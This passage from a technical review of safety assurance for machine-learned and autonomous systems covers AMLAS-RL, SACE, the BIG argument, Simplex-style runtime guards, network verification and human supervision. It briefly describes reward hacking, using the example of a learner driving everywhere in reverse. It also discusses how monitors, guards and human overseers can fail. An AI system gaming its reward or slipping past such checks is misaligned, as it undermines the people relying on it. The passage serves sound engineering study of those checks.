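Paterson and colleagues say AMLAS mainly covers offline supervised learning, where training ends before the model goes into use. They did not design it for generative models such as large language models. They also leave open how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify the data criteria on safety grounds, and how to monitor whether requirements and evidence remain valid in use. The stop-sign score and the urban fires suggest these gaps matter in practice. Neither SMIRK nor the wildfire network had entered service when the teams published, so these cases cannot show whether the method prevents accidents.

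Festor's team had already adapted AMLAS for the AI Clinician, which learned by reinforcement. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) turned such adaptations into a general method called AMLAS-RL. A reinforcement learner has no fixed dataset to inspect, because its own actions determine what it experiences next. The data stage therefore produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of three datasets. The four properties then apply largely to the simulator, which must imitate the physics accurately, cover the operating conditions and present inputs like those of the real sensors. The training plan must also make the learner explore widely enough.

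Engineers also have to judge safety over a sequence of actions, because a single turn of the wheel is rarely safe or unsafe by itself. They must look for reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger its load.

They tried the method on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out. It had to succeed in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. The verifiers ran 500 trials with random starting positions and 250 that began close to the obstacle:

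| Measure | Limit | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random trials but failed two of the three requirements near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the data stage. The shortfall in completed missions could be due to chance, because the standard error with 250 trials is about three percentage points. The vehicle must not stay in an unsafe zone for more than 20 steps, but the test result is an average. An average of 15.51 is compatible with many missions that went far beyond 20, just as a pooled 95% is compatible with the network missing one sign every time.

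## Arguing safety for the whole system

A component can meet all its requirements inside a system that is still dangerous, as when SMIRK braked on time but its car was going too fast to stop. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) draws on the official investigation to explain the causes, which were spread more widely than in the SMIRK example. The car's software kept changing how it classified Herzberg, and each time it lost the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also deactivated an automated braking system, and did little to check that the safety driver, who was distracted, was watching the road. Even a sound argument about the classifier alone would not have covered the lost record or the driver.

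McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as repeatedly sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. The system can understand a situation correctly and still make a dangerous decision. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insulin pump that correctly registers a rise in blood sugar but leaves the infusion rate unchanged.

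### The eight stages of SACE

SACE is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a whole autonomous system. Version 1.1 appeared in July 2026. Engineers follow it alongside their normal safety process, from the first concept down to the requirements on subsystems. At that point they can use AMLAS for learned components.

| Stage | What engineers have to establish |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Where, when and for which tasks the system will act by itself |
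| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Which situations and decisions could together lead to harm |
| 3. Safe operating concept | How the whole system must behave to keep those risks acceptable |
| 4. Safety requirements | What each part must do, without losing the intent of the level above |
| 5. Design | Whether the chosen design can meet the requirements |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Which new dangers the design itself introduces |
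| 7. Operation out of context | How the system stays safe in conditions outside its operating context |
| 8. Verification | Whether tests, simulation or proofs confirm that the system meets its requirements |

Engineers repeat stages 4 to 6 at each level of the design. Two of the "4+1" principles are to preserve intent and to control hazards that the design introduces. These stages apply both principles to the whole system instead of only its software.

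The operating context consists of the tasks the system performs by itself, a model of its surroundings, and the scenarios that may occur there. The model of the surroundings is a general version of the operational design domain used for cars. Choosing its level of detail is difficult. An office robot's model might list "walls", but it must also include their materials because a laser sensor can miss a translucent wall. But if the model includes everything, engineers face more combinations than they can analyse.

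The team also has to decide where to draw the system's boundary. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a description of the system should state what lies inside the assured boundary, what belongs to the environment, what is out of scope, and how the system may change while the safety claim applies. For the Tempe car, a boundary that left out the safety driver would have hidden one of the main weaknesses.

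### Inside and outside the operating context

The top claim in SACE is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Engineers support this with one claim about operation inside the defined context and another about operation outside it. A conventional system usually has an operator who can deal with conditions its designers did not expect, but a driverless car in a flash flood may not have one.

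Engineers write a safe operating concept for operation inside the context. It defines "sufficiently safe" and sets safety requirements for the system as a whole. It may also contain reduced operating domains, which are tighter limits for particular conditions. For example, if a shuttle's long-range sensors fail, it may continue at low speed until it has taken its passengers somewhere safe. The safety requirements describe behaviour visible from outside the vehicle, such as the distance it must keep from the car in front. Engineers later use that distance rule to derive requirements on the brakes.

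For operation outside the operating context, they must show that the system detects when it is leaving, that it then follows a strategy that minimises risk, and that the transition itself is safe. Detection can be difficult. For example, a car might have no instrument designed to check the rainfall limit in its operating context, so it relies on the sensor that controls the wipers. This is acceptable if the wipers switch to their fast setting in lighter rain than the limit, because the car then reacts early. Similarly, a drone that can fly safely in winds up to 15 km/h might use 12 km/h as its limit because its sensor readings are noisy and delayed.

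Giving control back to a person is often a poor strategy. Hawkins and colleagues report that a driver can take around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an autonomous car, which at 100 km/h covers almost a kilometre in that time. People are also bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs them, and they lose skills they seldom practise.

The whole argument depends on documents that could be wrong, such as the description of the context or the list of hazardous scenarios. The GSN diagram marks these places with a black square, called an assurance claim point, where engineers attach a separate argument for trusting the document. The main argument might show that the car controls every scenario on the list, while the attached argument gives reasons to believe that the list is complete. Goal 5 in the syringe pump's safety case had the same purpose. Keeping the two arguments separate lets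 an assessor accept the reasoning about the listed scenarios but reject the list. However, the evidence at these points comes largely from reviews, analysis and simulation, so the documents can still omit a danger that no reviewer thought of.

### From a cyclist at a roundabout to a detection distance

Several of the SACE examples concern a self-driving car that is about to turn right at a roundabout, in a country where people drive on the left. The operating context should list cyclists separately from cars, because a collision that slightly injures a car's occupants could kill a cyclist. At the entrance, the car can either enter or wait. Engineers compare both options with what is really on the roundabout and with what the car's software has registered:

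| Cyclist present? | Cyclist registered? | The car enters | The car waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Possible collision, despite correct detection | Safe |
| Yes | No | Possible collision | Safe, by luck |
| No | Yes | Safe, by luck | Needless stop; a car behind may hit it |
| No | No | Safe | Needless stop; a car behind may hit it |

In the main hazardous scenario, the car enters a roundabout while a cyclist is on it to the car's right. The definition does not specify whether the software has detected the cyclist, because a detection error is only one possible cause. It therefore also covers a car that detects the cyclist and enters anyway, a failure that no test of the detector would reveal.

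Hawkins and colleagues do not develop this example into detailed requirements, so the following numbers are invented. The safe operating concept might require the car to clear a cyclist's path at least one second before the cyclist arrives. Suppose the car starts to move half a second after the camera takes an image and needs four more seconds to clear the path. The cyclist must then be at least 5.5 seconds away. A cyclist at 25 km/h travels 6.9 metres per second, so the distance is

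6.9 m/s × 5.5 s ≈ 38 m.

The perception subsystem must detect every cyclist on the roundabout within 40 metres, with a small margin. The motor and its controls must move the car clear within four seconds.

These two requirements depend on each other. If ice makes the wheels slip, the car may need six seconds to clear the path instead of four. A cyclist 41 metres away would arrive after 5.9 seconds, while the car is still in the way. They would collide even though the detector met its requirement, which covers only cyclists within 40 metres. Engineers could increase the detection distance or define a reduced operating domain in which the car avoids roundabouts in icy weather, but they would find neither solution by examining only the detector.

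In stage 6, the team works in the other direction, from the design to its possible failures. Hawkins and colleagues suggest extra guidewords for the hazard study, including "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". Applying "intermittent" to the cyclist detector, the team should ask what happens if the detector loses the cyclist for a few frames. If the software then treats her as a new object with no known speed, the car has a weakness like the one in Tempe.

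### What SACE leaves out

SACE covers only work done before deployment. Its top claim concerns the system's whole life, so evidence from operation and maintenance must come from elsewhere. SACE also deals with one system at a time. Engineers consider how that system interacts with others, but not the extra risks that arise when a group of systems cooperates. For example, ten delivery robots might each stop correctly during a fire alarm but together block the exit.

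The largest omission is a definition of "sufficiently safe", which Hawkins and colleagues assume somebody else has supplied. They explain that defining it is difficult because people may tolerate less risk from an autonomous system than from a similar one under human control, and because autonomy adds new risks while it removes old ones. When the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, asked the public how safe a self-driving car should be, none of these options won a majority: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver.

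An overall average can also hide an unfair distribution of risk. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 90 car occupants and 10 cyclists a year, and self-driving cars would kill 35 occupants and 20 cyclists. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 55, but twice as many cyclists would die. Hawkins and colleagues mention a proposal to judge cars in specific scenarios instead, which should make such a shift easier to see, though someone would still have to decide whether the shift was acceptable.

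McDermid and colleagues report less practical experience with SACE than with AMLAS, and acknowledge that their approach does not specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs. The 2026 version still describes fuller case studies as planned. SACE has a clear structure, but there is little published evidence that it helps teams find more hazards.

### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) brings the question of acceptable risk into the safety case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument covers safety together with other values, such as privacy, fairness and people's control over their own lives, so that developers do not sacrifice these for safety without good reason. An integrated argument connects the social, ethical and technical claims so that a reader can trace one to another. A grounded argument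 links evidence about AI, such as an accuracy score, to established safety practice, such as identifying hazards and agreeing on an acceptable risk.

The structure has three levels, with an argument about ethical acceptability at the top. One or more system safety arguments, built with SACE, support it, and arguments about individual models support those. AMLAS provides the pattern for models with a specific purpose, and general-purpose models have a separate one.

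The top level of the argument comes from *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which applies it to an imaginary robotaxi service in a city centre. It uses four principles from medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect human autonomy, and be just. Transparency supports all four, because nobody can check the other claims without information.

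The argument about justice brings the others together in its main claim, that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected. Developers must show that no group bears risk without receiving any benefit, and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. In the invented figures above, the extra deaths among cyclists would count against this claim, even though total deaths fell. The developer would have to reduce the danger to cyclists or defend the trade-off openly.

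A sepsis experiment that Habli and colleagues describe shows what integration can achieve. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor can harm a patient, so the researchers checked how often a treatment model recommended a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. It did so in 756 of 2,160 cases, or 35%, while doctors had done so in 60, or 3%. The researchers gave the model information about the relative change in dose and added a penalty to its training loss:

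λ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0),

where V is the change in dose and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A change below 0.75 costs nothing, and larger changes cost progressively more. After retraining, the model recommended a large change in 170 cases, or 8%. A reader can follow the reasoning from the danger to a patient down to a term in an equation. But 8% is still almost three times the doctors' rate, and the equation cannot settle whether that is acceptable. That decision belongs to the arguments about the system and its ethics.

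### Beyond physical harm

BIG keeps the hazard-based method of older safety management, but makes safety part of a wider case for using the system. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that helps people with limited mobility to dress at home. A conventional hazard study would cover the risk that the robot could injure someone's arm. The robot also observes people while they are undressed, controls the curtains and heating, and lets a support team monitor the system.

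Its developers therefore need requirements about privacy and dignity, which can conflict with physical safety. If a person falls while undressed, for example, a camera link would help the support team judge the injury but also expose the person to strangers. Habli and colleagues suggest a method that turns social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms into formal rules, which software can then check for conflicts. People still have to decide which rule takes priority when two conflict.

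Engineers who take this wider view also need to know how people work in practice. In intensive care, the official procedure requires a written prescription before a nurse starts an infusion. In an emergency, a busy doctor may tell the nurse to begin and write the prescription later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first would follow the procedure but delay urgent treatment. Engineers who based the safety case only on the written procedure would miss this hazard.

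### Who is responsible for what

A safety case often relies on people to carry out tasks, so it matters whether each task has been assigned to someone who can do it. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility. Role responsibility covers the duties of a position, such as a safety driver's duty to watch the road. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. Legal responsibility can mean paying compensation or facing punishment, and moral responsibility concerns praise and blame.

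The four kinds of responsibility often fall on different parties. In Tempe, the driving software was a cause of the death, but software cannot be liable or deserve blame. Uber had also contributed through weak risk analysis and a poor safety culture. It settled the family's civil claim out of court, and prosecutors said in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for an operator who takes the blame for behaviour that others built into a system.

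To find such problems in advance, they draw diagrams from statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", where an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. The diagrams also include the resources that pass between actors, such as data and warnings. Reviewers then apply guidewords to each occurrence, much as in a HAZOP. For "missing", they look for a task that nobody has; for "duplicated", a task that two people may perform in conflicting ways; and for "overloaded", a person with too much to do.

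Ryan and colleagues tried this on a system they were developing to predict which patients with type 2 diabetes will have complications or events such as a heart attack within six months. The analysis showed that somebody needed to check the quality of the software tools and the training data. It also exposed a weakness in the proposed safeguards. In an extract that lists seven problems, the remedies for four include the doctor's own expertise, so one tired doctor in a short consultation could weaken all four, which would be a common cause failure in a fault tree.

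The method has had little testing. Its support so far comes from expert and peer review, and the analysis of Tempe used findings that investigators had already published. The Tempe diagram also leaves out the pedestrian, because she had no task in operating the car. Ryan and colleagues plan to find a way of including such people. Until they do, the method is better at identifying who has to control a risk than who bears it, and the justice argument requires both.

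### Whether the wider scope is manageable

A safety case that covers dignity and fairness as well as collisions could become too large for anyone to check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety cases can already be long because they analyse both systems and components. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that BIG needs a complex chain of reasoning and a great deal of evidence, and that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements.

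They propose handling the case's size by dividing it into linked modules and matching the effort to the risk. A data scientist can then work on the model argument without writing the one about justice. This should help, but some decisions affect several modules at once. If the car at the roundabout waits for larger gaps, cyclists are safer, passengers have slower journeys, and cars behind may be more likely to hit it. Someone has to understand the whole case well enough to notice these combined effects.

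Another worry is that engineers, who have no special authority on fairness, will decide whose safety counts most. Habli and colleagues want the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, to examine and accept the trade-offs. The SACE guidance adds that engineers already make these judgments. The people who design a car decide whether its risk is acceptable, while its occupants and other road users bear that risk. Engineers would still make these decisions if the safety case left out ethics, but the decisions would be harder to challenge.

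That is a good reason to write the judgments down, but it does not determine who should make them. To resolve trade-offs, Habli and colleagues point to reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which people adjust their general principles and judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Different groups may reach different results. If passengers accept a risk that cyclists reject, the justice argument can record the disagreement, but a regulator or legislature will probably have to resolve it.

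## Trusting the learned component as little as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, last revised June 2025) that the safety case for a system with a learned component should rely on that component as little as possible. They would surround it with guards, which are simpler systems that check its behaviour during operation, and base most of the confidence in the system on the guards.

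### The dependability perspective

Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that self-driving cars will have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which would be about as demanding as aviation's one-in-a-billion limit. Testing alone cannot demonstrate that level of safety, so engineers of conventional systems also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the design works. Nobody understands a trained network that well. Researchers can now link some clusters of artificial neurons to concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this still some way short of what assurance needs.

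Engineers can make a system dependable by keeping faults out of it (fault avoidance) or by detecting the errors that faults cause and correcting them before the system fails (fault tolerance). They can also plan for failure. For example, a failed train should stop and leave service, and after a crash the railway should revise its signalling. Bloomfield and Rushby call this ability to recover resilience.

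Conventional assurance depends mostly on fault avoidance. Bloomfield and Rushby reject fault avoidance as the main strategy for learned components, and regard proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI as speculative. They prefer fault tolerance wherever engineers can define a dangerous state. Resilience suits new uses in which society can accept some failures and learn from them, but not uses in which failure could cause irreversible harm.

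The opposite view, called the trustworthiness perspective, seeks assurance of the model itself through careful training, testing and analysis. AMLAS is closer to this view. A safety case can fall anywhere between the two views, depending on how much it relies on the quality of the learned component. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain origin in a similar way, relying on it little and protecting the system against it.

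Guards can be simple because safety often depends on a few outside measurements. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of a nuclear reactor, whose protection system needs only some readings of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, not a detailed model of the core. Operators can run the plant however they like as long as the readings stay within a region known to be safe.

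### A guarded car, step by step

The Simplex architecture is the best-known arrangement of this kind. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant for testing new, complex controllers safely on critical systems. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a backup controller that engineers can assure, and a runtime monitor that switches control between them. Engineers have to design the switching rule for each use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* adds that the backup need not do the same job as the main controller. For example, a car's backup can stop the car instead of driving it to its destination.

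Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier guard for cars. A lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional algorithm groups the returns into objects. Geometry guarantees that the algorithm detects an object of height y at distance x whenever

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. In an invented example, k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres, so the guard detects an object half a metre tall from 40 metres away. If the brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, a car travelling at v metres per second needs

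0.5v + v²/12

metres to stop. This comes to 40 metres at about 19 metres per second, so the guard can protect such an object only while the car stays below 69 km/h. For an object 30 centimetres tall, the detection distance falls to 20 metres and the highest safe speed to 46 km/h. Someone therefore has to decide what the smallest obstacle is before anyone can set the car's top speed.

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), at which it needs 26.25 metres to stop, and the guard makes a decision ten times a second:

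1. The learned controller has overlooked an obstacle and proposes to hold its speed for the next tenth of a second.
2. The monitor has detected the obstacle with the lidar, 27 metres ahead.
3. The switching logic calculates that the proposed action would leave only 25.5 metres, which is less than the car needs, and rejects it.
4. The backup controller takes over and brakes fully.
5. The car stops 0.75 metres short of the obstacle, in its safe state.

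A tenth of a second earlier, the obstacle was 28.5 metres away. The same proposal would have left 27 metres, so the learned controller kept control. The proof of safety does not depend on how the learned controller works. The car starts in a state from which it can stop, and the logic accepts only actions that keep it in such a state, so it can always stop.

The guard's protection depends on its assumptions. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car by only 3 metres per second every second, stopping takes 45 metres, and the guard would act 18 metres too late. The detection guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is. The safe state may not be safe everywhere, since a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway endangers others.

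Guards also reduce performance. Bansal and colleagues report that the earlier design could make a car much too cautious even when its learned components worked perfectly, because the guard could respond only by stopping the car. In their version, the guard first sends the violated limit back to the learned controller, which makes a new plan, such as changing lanes. The car follows the new plan if it passes the same check, and brakes otherwise.

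The backup's abilities also limit the learned controller. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) study mobile robots that follow a path. Their backup has a proven "region of attraction", the set of states from which the backup will bring the robot back under control, and the learned controller may act only inside that region. A cautious proof produces a small region, so the learned controller is interrupted often. Jäger and colleagues therefore prepare several backups and work out during operation which region applies. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

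A guard needs its own hazard analysis because an unnecessary intervention can itself be dangerous. If the car's guard makes ten checks a second and wrongly brakes in one of every million, it will brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. The two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX resulted from an automatic function that pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. In a milder case, SMIRK's safety cage blocked braking for the construction worker.

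### When failure rates do not multiply

Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to argue that even an imperfect guard will help enormously, because the argument assumes that the guard and the learned controller fail independently. Under that assumption, if the controller and a separately developed guard each fail in one of every 10,000 dangerous situations, both should fail together once in 100 million.

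Let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that the two systems fail in a particular scene, and let E stand for the average over all scenes. Even if chance alone decides the outcome within each scene,

P(both fail) = E[q₁q₂] = E[q₁] × E[q₂] + Cov(q₁, q₂).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when scenes difficult for one system tend to be difficult for the other. Suppose that one scene in 100 is difficult, that each system fails in 1% of difficult scenes, and that neither fails in the rest. Each still has an average failure rate of one in 10,000. But they fail together in one of every million scenes, 100 times as often as we would calculate by simple multiplication.

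A shared cause can make two systems fail together far more often than their separate failure rates suggest. Suppose the learned component and its guard each fail in one scene out of 10,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail together in one scene out of 100 million. If low sun blinds both in one scene out of 100,000, they will fail together at least 1,000 times as often as that, even though low sun may cause only a tenth of each system's failures. Improving the guard's performance in every other scene would barely reduce the rate of joint failures.

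Engineers can look for signs of dependence, but Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm independence at the level that critical systems require. Engineers also keep finding new kinds of unusual scenes as they collect more data. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise self-driving taxi, which dragged them several yards. Two perception systems could easily both be trained without examples of such an event. Adelard considers training copies of a model on different subsets of the data, or on the same data in a different order. It expects this to provide some diversity, but not to remove more important shared causes of failure, such as incomplete requirements.

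A very simple guard allows a better argument, because engineers may be able to show that it probably contains no faults. Whether it contains a fault does not depend on which scene the car meets. If the learned controller fails once in 10,000 scenes and engineers are 99% sure that the guard is fault-free, the chance of a joint failure is at most 10⁻⁴ × 0.01, or one in a million. This calculation holds even if the two systems tend to fail in the same scenes, but it requires a guard that can detect the hazard without machine learning.

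### How a guard perceives its surroundings

That condition is hard to meet for a car in a city. Bloomfield and Rushby divide an autonomous system into perception, which builds a model of the surroundings, and action, which uses that model to decide what to do. Conventional software can check an action against the laws of physics. But if perception has missed a pedestrian, a guard that uses the same model will miss her too.

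Some systems avoid the problem. A conventional navigation system can keep a drone inside a permitted area, and a shuttle bus on its own fenced track has no need to recognise cyclists. For other systems, Bloomfield and Rushby compare several architectures, including these:

| Architecture | Assurance of the whole system |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and control, with no guard | None |
| The same, with a conventional backup that has its own sensing | Strong for the hazards that the backup covers, but its interventions may be crude and frequent |
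| The same, with a guard that uses the learned perception and no backup | None, because the guard inherits the errors of perception |
| Two different learned perception systems that build one model for the controller and the guard | Weak, because nobody can say how much the diversity helps |
| Two learned perception systems, a guard and a conventional backup | Strong for the hazards that the backup covers, with fewer crude interventions |

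Automatic emergency braking, the obvious backup for a car, covers too few kinds of accident. One official American study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and only some of these are forward collisions. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing braking systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at junctions. In favour of such simple guards, Bloomfield and Rushby also mention the argument that accidents have varied causes, but a car in its last second can do little except brake or swerve, so the guard may not need to identify the cause.

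Learned perception could act earlier and more gently, but the Tempe accident shows how it can go wrong. The car's radar first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. The lidar classification then went from "other" to vehicle, alternated between the two, and changed to bicycle, then to unknown, and back to bicycle 1.2 seconds before the impact. A guard that treated her as a solid object with a margin around it would not have needed these labels, but it would still have had to predict that she would enter the car's path.

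Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the guard a simplified perception system of this kind, ideally with its own sensors. This system and the main one will sometimes disagree, which causes false alarms, and merging their results can introduce new errors. A more ambitious proposal is based on a theory of human perception. The system continually predicts its sensor readings and investigates when a prediction is wrong. If a vehicle ahead suddenly vanishes, the system might infer that an undetected white lorry is hiding the vehicle, and slow down. The design is reasonable, but Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence in it.

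Engineers can also divide the operational design domain into much smaller ones, called micro-ODDs, and build a separate backup for each. Radar with emergency braking may suit slow traffic. On a motorway, the backup could use cameras and conventional image processing to look further ahead and reduce speed. Each backup becomes easier to assure, but the car needs an assured way to recognise which micro-ODD it is in. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is a simpler task that may not require machine learning.

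Perception matters less when people or software can check the AI system's output before use. A conventional simulator can test a proposed cooling system, and a verification tool can check a plan or a piece of code. It then does not matter how the AI arrived at its proposal, and Adelard notes that one good design among many failures is enough if the evaluation can identify it. The checking tool limits this approach, since a simulator built for symmetrical aircraft might give wrong results for a lopsided one.

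For systems that act in real time, the main way to limit trust in the learned component is to use layers of defence. A nuclear plant has an operational control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds while it continues to run, and an assured shutdown system. The limitation system does not have to be perfect, because its purpose is to make expensive emergency shutdowns rare. In a car, the main system might identify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency backup, which detects only an obstruction, would brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer could avoid this by changing lanes earlier.

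This argument is strong where an assured last layer exists. For a hazard that only learned perception can detect, such as a misread traffic light, the safety case still depends on diversity whose value is unknown. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both perspectives are therefore necessary. They consider approaches based on trustworthy perception good practice, but not yet an adequate basis for assurance.

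### What mathematical proof can establish

Formal verification might reduce the need for guards by proving properties of the network itself. The usual property is local robustness, which means that changing each pixel of a given image by up to ε will not change the network's answer. A verification tool covers all the changed images together by calculating a range for each neuron's value and carrying the ranges through the network. Suppose the score for "pedestrian" exceeds the next class's score by 2a − b, where a and b are neuron values, a must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.5. The difference is then at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the answer cannot change. If the calculated minimum is negative, the ranges may be too wide, so the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. This can take too long, because the number of cases may grow exponentially.

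An annual competition measures progress. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part, with 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were 30 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by a proof or by finding a counterexample. Its results on six of the sets show how much depends on the network and the property:

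| Task | Network | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 45 networks with 300 neurons each | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying photographs | 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Detecting objects | Much reduced version of YOLO, 52 × 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Recognising indoor objects as the camera moves | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | 93 | 6 | 1 |
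| Classifying small images | Transformers with about 70,000 parameters | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | Simplified networks with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The aircraft problems once took from seconds to days each to solve, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem. The aircraft networks have only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can write safety requirements directly in terms of those inputs. The leading tools also solved every problem about the stability of a small flight controller. Proof is now a practical source of evidence for small controllers with physical inputs, and it could help to assure a learned backup.

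The results for images are harder to use. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2025 that robustness proofs had worked only for relatively simple systems, and Bansal and colleagues still consider the networks in self-driving cars too large for them. The 138-million-parameter network shows that size alone is no longer a barrier, although some of the 18 verification problems for it allowed only a single pixel to change. Like DeepCert's proofs about fog, these proofs apply only to particular images, whereas a safety case needs evidence that the network will answer correctly on the road. The proofs for the moving camera covered tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

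Verification tools also make mistakes. Fourth-placed NeuralSAT received 94 penalties for wrong or unsupported answers, and even the winner received one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems but received ten penalties elsewhere. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no penalties in the main track, and its developers had built it in two months with an AI programming tool. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, so that users would not have to trust the tool that produced them.

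### People as guards

Adelard expects that when a monitor detects a problem, the system will usually have to hand over to a person, since no conventional backup can do the same task. It distinguishes three levels of human involvement. A person "in command" starts each task, a person "in the loop" approves the important decisions, and a person "on the loop" watches and intervenes when necessary. For nuclear uses, Adelard considers a person in the loop the most realistic option, with a person in command for more critical tasks or while a new system is on trial.

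Human supervision is a safeguard only if the person can recognise that something is wrong and still has time to reach a safe state. It is most promising when the output doesn't need to be acted on immediately, as with a proposed design or maintenance schedule, and when the person could do the task without the AI. The physicians who said they would stop most of the unsafe sepsis doses had both advantages, but a less extreme error would have been harder for them to notice.

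The guard in the car example had to make each decision within a tenth of a second, faster than any human supervisor could. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car in Tempe had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes when it alerted its driver, 0.2 seconds before the collision. The driver had been streaming a television programme. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, treats this as an example of the "vigilance decrement", the decline in attention during long periods of monitoring. Punishing the driver does not prevent this decline, because it affects attentive people too.

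More time does not help a supervisor who has misunderstood the situation. In 1989 the left engine of a British Midland airliner failed near Kegworth in England, and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots shut down the right engine because it had supplied the cabin air on earlier versions of the aircraft. Several instruments correctly indicated the left engine, but the pilots did not change their minds, and 47 people died. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that an AI assistant would have to recognise such a false belief and point the pilots to the evidence against it, which requires a model of what the pilots think.

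Adelard warns that organisations often add a person to the loop as a "liability sink", although that person may have to detect and resolve errors that nobody can easily explain. Legal requirements for supervision do not necessarily prevent this. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that rules on "human oversight", such as those in the EU's AI Act, may give legal force to vague or inconsistent ideas of oversight and control. A safety case that counts a person as a guard should therefore include evidence about that person's performance, such as how many faults operators detect in realistic trials and how quickly they act.

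Engineers can sometimes use an AI system to check decisions instead of making them. Adelard suggests that a person could continue to make the decision while the AI raises an alert when its output differs from the person's decision. This could reduce mistakes in frequent, monotonous tasks, and if the AI fails to raise an alert, the person's decision stands as it would have without the system. The benefit would shrink if operators relied on the alerts and checked their own work less carefully.

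## Judging safety by the record in operation

Guards, proofs and safety arguments all rely on predictions of how a system will behave. Once the system is in use, people can also count the harm it does. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. No other driverless service has published a comparable record, so Waymo's is the best available test of how far operating results can show that a system is safe.

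### The case for results

Safety assurance is meant to prevent injuries, so the injuries a system causes in operation matter more than gaps in its documentation. Suppose two fleets drive the same streets and one injures a fifth as many people as the other. A resident has good reason to prefer that fleet even if the other has the better safety case. Authorities license human drivers on similar grounds. An examiner watches a learner drive and doesn't require proof of how the learner's brain recognises a pedestrian.

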